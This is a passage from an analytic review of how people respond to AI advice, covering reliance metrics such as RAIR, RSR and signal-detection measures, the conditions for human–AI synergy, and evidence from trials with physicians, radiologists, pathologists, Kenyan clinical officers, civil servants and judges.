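Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures from the four combinations in which exactly one of the user and the AI was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR), the *h* of the earlier accuracy formula, shows how often users who were wrong switch to right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR), or 1 − *f*, shows how often users who were right resist wrong advice. Writing *N* for the number of cases with each code:

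$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{N_{011}}{N_{011} + N_{010}} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{N_{101}}{N_{101} + N_{100}}$$

They left out the other four because, when the user and the AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whose judgement the user relied on. The omission also matters for accountability. A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of the software's advice has failed differently from one who would have missed the disease anyway, and a measure that counts every accepted error does not distinguish between them.

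Other researchers label the combinations differently. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes in which 011, where the AI corrects the user, is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing studies therefore requires checking which combinations each label covers.

### Judging advice and being willing to follow it

RAIR and RSR mean little separately. A user who switches at random to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 60% and an RSR of about 40%. A user who switches at random in 20% of disagreements will have about 20% and 80%. Both pairs add up to about 100%, as they do for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong. A total above 100% is evidence of some ability to judge the advice.

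In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%, a total of only 101.5%. People kept their first answer about 70% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong, which looks more like stubbornness than judgement, though the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell to 69.5%, for a total of 108.3%. That may be a real improvement in judgement, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

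Changing the advice can also make people more willing to follow it without making them much better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants received separate advice for each type of input instead of one combined verdict. They followed right advice more often than those given the combined verdict (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The difference between how often people followed right and wrong advice was only slightly larger with separate advice (12.8 percentage points against 11.6).

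Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives each of these qualities its own number. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to advice. In the notation used here:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{RAIR}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{RSR})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{RAIR}) + \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{RSR})\right]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *d′* measures how well a user separates right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who follows advice at random. *c* measures the user's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and is positive for someone inclined to reject it. Across the paper's ten datasets, when people's first answer differed from the advice, they adopted the advice on average 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give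 a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were modestly able to tell right advice from wrong and strongly inclined to keep their first answer.

If *d′* is low, reviewers need better evidence or more skill. If *d′* is reasonable but *c* is badly placed, telling them how accurate the AI is may be enough.

### When the pair beats the user and when it beats the AI

Whether a given RAIR and RSR are good enough depends on how often the user and the AI are each right when the other is wrong. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, *b* the share in which only the user is right, and *s* the share in which both are right. Assume that the final answer stands whenever the user and the AI agree, and that if both are wrong the final answer is wrong too. The three accuracies are then

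$$\text{user} = s + b \qquad \text{AI} = s + a \qquad \text{pair} = s + \text{RAIR}\cdot a + \text{RSR}\cdot b$$

Subtracting the user's accuracy from the pair's shows that the pair beats the user when

$$\text{RAIR}\cdot a > (1 - \text{RSR})\cdot b$$

In words, the advice must correct more answers than it spoils. Subtracting the AI's accuracy instead shows that the pair beats the AI when

$$\text{RSR}\cdot b > (1 - \text{RAIR})\cdot a$$

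Here the user must catch more AI errors than they introduce by rejecting correct advice. Synergy requires both conditions. These hold even when the user and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, unlike the earlier formula for the accuracy of a final decision.

In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and the software in 90. Only the software is right in 27 cases, and only the doctor in 7. If the doctor responds to advice like the average person in *Beyond AI advice*, with a RAIR of 34% and an RSR of 80%, the advice corrects about 9 answers and spoils 1 or 2, so the doctor improves from 70 to about 78. This is well short of 90 because the doctor rejects right advice about 18 times and catches only 5 or 6 of the software's errors. With the same RSR, the doctor would need a RAIR above 79% to beat the software.

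If both conditions hold, multiplying them together and cancelling *a* and *b* gives RAIR + RSR > 1. So users who follow advice at random cannot achieve synergy, however accurate the AI is. Some ability to judge advice is necessary but may not be enough, since the doctor in the example has a RAIR and RSR that add up to 114% and still makes the software's decisions worse.

### The "dominance trap"

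Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved the same result in terms of the eight combinations. They call it algorithmic correction when 011 is more common than 100, which is the condition for beating the user, and human correction when 101 is more common than 010, which is the condition for beating the AI. They showed that if users keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the user, human correction alone is enough, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the user.

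They then applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing the advice. The RAIR and RSR figures below come from the published counts.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Pair | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
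| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

In the last three studies, the clinician and AI together beat either one alone. In the first four, the AI was clearly more accurate than the clinicians, and its advice helped them, but the pair still did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, so the pair loses the benefit of human judgement.

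Their own counts point to a different explanation. In those four studies, clinicians resisted wrong advice in 85–91% of the cases where they had been right, so they were still correcting the AI. They failed the condition because they also rejected right advice in most of the cases where they had been wrong. In the knee study, clinicians caught 202 of the AI's errors but kept 238 wrong answers of their own that the AI would have corrected. Designers who accepted the trap as described might add friction to make clinicians more independent, even though these clinicians already kept their first answers too often.

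Part of the pattern also follows arithmetically from the AI's accuracy. When the AI is more accurate, users have fewer of its errors to catch and more correct advice they could wrongly reject, so the same RAIR and RSR can produce synergy with a mediocre AI but not with a good one. In all three successful studies, the AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians.

The spinal X-ray study did not meet the assumption behind the two conditions. Clinicians changed 16 answers from right to wrong although the AI had agreed with them, and reached the right answer 10 times when both they and the AI had been wrong. Under Campagner and colleagues' general theorem, which covers this case, synergy requires each kind of correction to outnumber the corresponding mistakes by more than the difference between those two figures, here 6. The actual margins were 36 and 33, so the clinicians and the AI easily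 achieved synergy.

The ulcerative colitis study is a reason not to treat any fixed level of RAIR as a pass mark. The clinicians followed correct advice in only a third of the cases where they needed it, yet clinicians and AI together did slightly better than either alone.

### Physicians and an AI that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to work through the whole calculation. They built an LLM system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers multiple-choice questions with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the system's choice and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and gave a final answer, for a total of 736 decisions.

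Physicians were right in 70.8% of the decisions alone and 82.6% with the AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Combining these totals with the paper's figures for RAIR and RSR gives all eight combinations:

| Before the advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
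| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

RAIR was therefore 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%, and RSR was 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%. The AI alone was right in 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The advice corrected far more answers than it spoiled, so the physicians were 11.8 percentage points more accurate with it than without it. But they caught only 31 of the AI's errors and rejected correct advice 61 times, so even with advice they were 4.9 points less accurate than the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the assisted physicians did not exceed the AI's accuracy.

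Rejecting right advice was a more common mistake than false reliance, which the paper's title emphasises. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but only 17 of these changes came from following wrong advice. In the other 6, the AI had agreed with the physician's original answer.

The 87.5% does not justify letting the system answer patients by itself. The researchers used only questions for which the system classified the sources it found as sufficient, about 45% of the original set, and exam questions leave out most of what happens in a consultation. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The bottom row of the table is weak evidence against that. When the first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, the second answer was never right, though those questions were probably harder.

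#### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

The physicians' ratings of the citations were closely related to whether they followed the AI's advice. When the AI's answer was correct, they switched to it in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) if they saw no support. Perceived support was harmful when the AI's answer was wrong. Physicians then kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 (92.0%) if they did not.

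When a citation seemed to support the advice, physicians followed it 77% of the time if the advice was right and 65% if it was wrong. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like evidence without establishing the answer. Karnatak and colleagues warn that citations alone don't give users access to the evidence, and this applies even to these physicians. They were specialists who had to rate every passage before deciding, and many would read less in a busy clinic.

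The size of the effect is uncertain. The 34.8% comes from 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely both to see support for the alternative and to switch to it. If so, the citations caused less of the change than the figures suggest.

The physicians had reason to take the citations into account, because apparent support was a useful signal overall. Among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But the signal failed in the cases where the AI most needed correcting.

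#### How much better they could have done

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that many experiments have found people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone. They propose comparing users with a perfectly rational person who has the same information. That person's accuracy is the highest the user and AI could reach together. To show synergy, the user and AI must be more accurate together than either would be alone. If the better of the two is already close to the maximum alone, training can't produce much synergy. Guo and colleagues divide a user's shortfall from the rational person into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

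Chanda and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of this comparison. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. A rational physician who knew only whether the citations seemed to support the AI would follow it every time, because it was right in 121 of the 144 decisions with apparent support and in 50 of the 75 without. That physician would be right in 171 of the 219. The real physicians followed the AI in 127 and were right in 141. The citation ratings alone could not have produced synergy. To beat the AI, the physicians would have needed to use something else they knew, such as the details of the case or how sure they were of their first answer.

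### How many decisions a test needs

RSR is hard to measure when the AI is good, because it depends only on cases where the advice was wrong and the user was right alone. Suppose the advice is wrong in 4% of cases and users alone are right in 70% of those. Informative cases then make up 0.04 × 0.70 = 2.8% of the total, and collecting 50 of them takes

$$\frac{50}{0.04 \times 0.70} \approx 1{,}790 \text{ decisions}$$

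Even 50 informative cases give a rough answer. If RSR is 65%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 350 informative cases, or 12,500 decisions. These figures assume independent decisions, so an organisation will need more data if most of it comes from a few reviewers or a few difficult cases.

A reviewer who makes 200 decisions will meet only five or six informative cases. If there are five and the reviewer resists the wrong advice in all of them, their RSR will be 100% and their *d′* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction for such small counts. The tester adds 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the number of chances, so five out of five becomes 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%. The correction makes it possible to calculate *d′*, but five cases are still too few to rank colleagues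 by.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by including more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. At that rate, if users working alone were right 70% of the time, it would take about 143 decisions to get 50 informative cases. Organisations can do something similar in live use by deliberately adding errors to the advice.

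However, the overall accuracy from such a test can be misleading. In Schemmer and colleagues' group without explanations, people were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice, so the advice seemed to do slight harm. If the advice had been right 86% of the time and the same people had shown the same RAIR and RSR, their accuracy would have risen to about 65%, assuming they were equally accurate alone on both kinds of review. Anyone who uses a test with extra errors should therefore measure RAIR and RSR in the test, then calculate accuracy with the proportions of right and wrong advice found in real work.

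People may also respond differently when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a well-known effect in visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. In one of its experiments, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one. Combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate, because most of them made the same mistake. These people were labelling items, not weighing advice, but wrong advice is also a rare target. A reviewer who catches most errors in a test where half the advice is wrong may catch a much smaller share at work, where 4% is wrong.

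### What laboratory measures miss

RAIR and RSR require a first answer, which many workplaces never record. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to commit to one may anchor on it, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR compared with ordinary work. Where it is safe, an organisation could instead withhold the advice in a random sample of cases and compare accuracy with and without it. Making this comparison separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong would show how much the advice helps and how much it harms, but not which individual answers changed.

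The people in experiments often differ from those who make the decisions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and 7 used a simulated AI. Half acknowledged the limits of recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise. A volunteer who earns a few cents for a correct answer has less reason to check the advice than a doctor treating a patient, but also doesn't have other patients waiting or a manager counting how often the AI is overridden.

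Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, list further limits of judging a pair by whether it achieves synergy. Synergy can be measured only once the right answers are known, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice, and the result may not hold after a software update. The measure also ignores the size of the gain and the time spent to get it. A pair can achieve synergy even when its accuracy is too low for most hospitals, as when the user alone is right in 40% of cases, the AI alone in 45%, and the pair in 48%.

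An average can also hide harm to a smaller group. If advice improves accuracy by 5 points for 900 patients and reduces it by 20 points for another 100, there are still 25 more right decisions overall. A hospital would notice the harm only if it calculated results for each group, and the smaller group will contain very few of the informative cases needed to calculate RSR. The measures also count every mistake equally, whether it leads to a stroke or an unnecessary follow-up appointment. A hospital can correct for this by weighting each corrected or spoiled answer by the harm at stake before comparing the two sides of each condition.

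Finally, the eight combinations suit questions with one right answer. An LLM's ten-page report may contain 60 true statements, three false ones and a serious omission, and the reviewer neither accepts nor rejects it as a whole. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats each statement as a separate test, counting the errors a person corrects and the true statements they wrongly change. This works for what the AI wrote, but to measure omissions, an expert has to list in advance what the report should have contained.

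## What professionals do with right and wrong advice

Many experiments don't publish enough detail to calculate RAIR and RSR, but hundreds report how well people performed with and without AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. On average, people did better with AI than alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

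### The average across 420 papers

The papers measured different things, including speed, accuracy and creative quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{mean with AI} - \text{mean of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread, and *J* is a number slightly below one that corrects a bias in small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by *g* = 0.53. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 5 points, which puts the average person with AI ahead of roughly 70% of the people working without it. People with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), which is 3.5 points lower on the same exam.

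The second figure is much less certain than the first. It comes from 171 results in 54 experiments, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, and leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair. If the person and the AI are equally good, one of them will usually score higher by luck, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. A hospital that must choose between them in advance can't know which one will score higher.

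Results varied widely, and about 93% of the variation in each comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. The average therefore predicts little about a particular workplace. People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants, so experiments on them may understate the benefit to professionals. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues examined these features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the patterns as ideas for future experiments.

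AI agents did most of the analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. The researchers did similarly small checks themselves. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, so the newest AI models are probably under-represented.

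*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same team, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its averages were similar, at 0.64 and −0.23, though the two analyses share almost no studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the 2024 findings, the combination was most promising where people outperformed the AI. This is compatible with the larger gains from a stronger AI in 2026 because the two results use different comparisons. A stronger AI can correct more of a person's mistakes, but it is also harder for the combination to outperform.

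### How experience changes the response to wrong advice

A pooled average combines results from right and wrong advice, so researchers who want to study wrong advice usually plant errors in the advice they give. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

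| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a department that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still made mistakes in over half the cases.

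The table doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. They would probably have scored between the two columns, because right suggestions helped them and wrong ones misled them. The researchers also made up the AI, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The three groups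 performed almost identically without the AI, so the very experienced readers' advantage was in how they handled false marks. However, 30 readings per group is a small sample.

Professional readers can also make mistakes when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so such mistakes would happen less often in a clinic.

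#### Physicians with training in AI

Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not reliably protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

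Physicians who received error-free recommendations in all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the sound recommendations in the other three cases helped both groups equally, the gap in the three cases with flawed recommendations would average about 28 points.

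Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. No group worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from help that the second group didn't receive rather than harm from the errors.

#### How many would have made the same mistake alone

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates following AI advice from independently agreeing with it. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only 140. When the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 57% of cases with the suggestion visible and in 40% with it hidden. Much of the apparent over-reliance was therefore agreement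 that would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

By the published counts, physicians' first diagnoses matched the AI's right suggestions in 82% of cases when they could see them and 64% when they couldn't, a difference of 18 points. So seeing the suggestions increased agreement with right and wrong ones by about the same amount. The physicians still benefited overall, because the AI was right more often than wrong. With its help, they included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. The cases were unusually difficult, the physicians without AI couldn't look anything up, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the system.

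People may also respond to wrong advice in much the same way regardless of who gives it. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### When professionals don't use right advice

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which AI advice did little harm. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital diagnosed 658 lung-tissue cases with and without an AI's prediction, with a four-week break between the two rounds. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. A pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it in only 32 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.6%).

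The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, which probably means 15 cases that all eight pathologists read. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. Guo and colleagues describe all 93 as pathologists adopting the AI's errors.

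Those 81 shared mistakes are still a problem for a hospital that relies on pathologists to catch the AI's errors, because the cases that were hard for the AI were mostly hard for the pathologists too. Working alone, pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of the readings where the AI was wrong.

Pathologists lost more accuracy by not following right predictions than by following wrong ones. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, about six percentage points more often than the pathologists were with its help. Based on the published counts, they gave a wrong final diagnosis about 350 times when the AI's prediction was right, nearly four times as often as their final diagnosis agreed with a wrong prediction. Their RAIR was about 57%, somewhat lower than that of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study.

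#### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI assistant built on GPT-4o and another 51 to work as usual. Between April and July 2025, both groups together saw 9,691 enrolled patients. The assistant read each officer's notes and responded automatically with green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns.

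Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. "Failure" included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and receiving an inappropriate prescription. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The researchers sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

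A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response clinically unjustified in 716 cases.

Most of the unjustified responses must have been to good advice. Even if every response to the 82 neutral or bad outputs was unjustified, at least 634 unjustified responses were to advice that the panel considered appropriate. At most 195 of these can have come from officers who followed the advice fully, so in at least 439 cases an officer ignored some or all of it without good reason, in the panel's view. An officer may sometimes have known something that wasn't in the record, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test.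 Red alerts are also an unusual sample, because they appear only when the AI flags a serious problem with what the officer has written.

The AI did improve the officers' work in other respects. In a review of 2,000 consultations, officers with the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment failures did not fall noticeably, perhaps because only about 2% of patients in each group had one and the clinics already audited their care.

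#### Why professionals pass up good advice

Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 American physicians on written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). As Sánchez reports, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those with only conventional resources 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations. Only the last two would clearly count as under-reliance, because a physician who writes a poor prompt may never see the right advice.

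Medical Economics attributes part of the problem to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It says roughly 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, most strongly among highly trained experts. If so, some of the experts' resistance to wrong advice may come from a general reluctance to take advice. The aneurysm study can't rule this out, because the counts above cover only false marks. An organisation that chooses experienced reviewers because they resist wrong advice should also check how often they reject right advice.

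### Officials and judges

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They compared how readily people followed a prediction from an algorithm and an equivalent one from a human expert when other information suggested the prediction was wrong. People didn't defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. This fits the finding that physicians were misled about equally by an AI and a human expert. The experiments show that officials didn't treat algorithms as a special authority, but not that they are good at resisting wrong advice.

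The researchers also looked for "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in the second experiment, which had 904 participants, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but they did not find it in the experiment with civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public.

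Selective adherence would be hard to notice. Suppose an official follows 80% of fraud warnings about immigrants and 40% of equally accurate warnings about other people. Each decision can look reasonable, and a manager who sees only the overall rate, which is 60% if the groups are the same size, would not notice a problem. The manager would have to compare the rates for the two groups.

Field studies of American judges, who have used statistical risk scores for years, mostly find that the scores change less than their supporters hoped. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) analysed more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases before trial rose only slightly. The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits, which a study lasting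 only a few months would have missed.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so these judges may have agreed that a young defendant was likely to reoffend and still rejected the longer sentence that the score seemed to imply.

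Bail decisions allow a cleaner test, because the judge's main task is to predict whether the defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Telling all judges to override less often would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. A court would do better to measure how accurate each judge's overrides are, although it may take years to accumulate enough cases.

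### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from how often the advice was wrong. Take the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who were right 79.7% of the time after a right suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, their overall accuracy is

$$0.70 \times 79.7\% + 0.30 \times 19.8\% \approx 62\%$$

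If only 2.3% of suggestions were wrong, as in the pathology trial, the same radiologists would be right about 78% of the time. Wrong advice would lower their overall accuracy by between one and two percentage points, compared with 18 in the experiment, even though they would be just as easy to mislead. A low rate of harm in a trial is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers can catch errors. There may just have been few errors to catch, and a software update or a different group of patients could make errors more common.

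The AI's accuracy relative to the professional's matters here too, as it did in the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The pathologists' AI was far more accurate than they were, so they lost most by rejecting its advice. In the Spanish simulation, the physicians and the AI were about equally accurate, and the AI's suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations, so following it was much riskier.

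Some errors are also easier to check than others. An expert can dismiss a false mark on a brain scan by looking at the marked artery, but checking a BI-RADS rating means reading the whole mammogram again. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps in images but hasn't clearly improved their open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it directly.

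People can also learn to recognise an AI's errors if they find out afterwards who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants no such feedback. In the studies that did, the person and the AI together did somewhat better relative to whichever of them was better alone, though the evidence is tentative. Many professionals get little feedback at work either. A pathologist may hear about a wrong diagnosis months later, and a judge never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended.

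The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge, because none of these studies varied them. Participants in a simulation also have no reason to fear blame, and that fear can make professionals more or less likely to follow advice. A doctor may follow the AI because departing from its advice would be hard to defend, or ignore it because the doctor will be held responsible for the result.

The best evidence that laboratory results exaggerate everyday harm comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. Cancers between screenings were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with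 1.76. That rate should have been higher if readers had often overlooked cancers that the AI missed, because more women would have developed symptoms before their next screening.

However, outcomes like these show only the combined effect of good and bad responses to advice. The Kenyan trial may eventually help separate the two, because its clinical officers wrote their notes before the AI commented on them, so the notes are close to a first answer. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, AI responses and expert ratings by June 2027. Researchers might then be able to estimate how often officers treating real patients abandoned a sound plan because of wrong advice.

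## Choosing when and how the advice is shown

An organisation can change how people respond to AI advice without changing the advice. It can show the advice before or after people form their own view, make the advice harder to accept without thinking, and choose what appears beside it. It can also divide the work differently, or have a second AI check the first.

### Who gives an opinion first

People who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it, starting from that answer and adjusting too little. Having them answer before they see it lets them form an independent view, but they may then cling to that view, and the extra step takes time.

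The best direct comparison is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before the physicians answered. In the other, the physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers.

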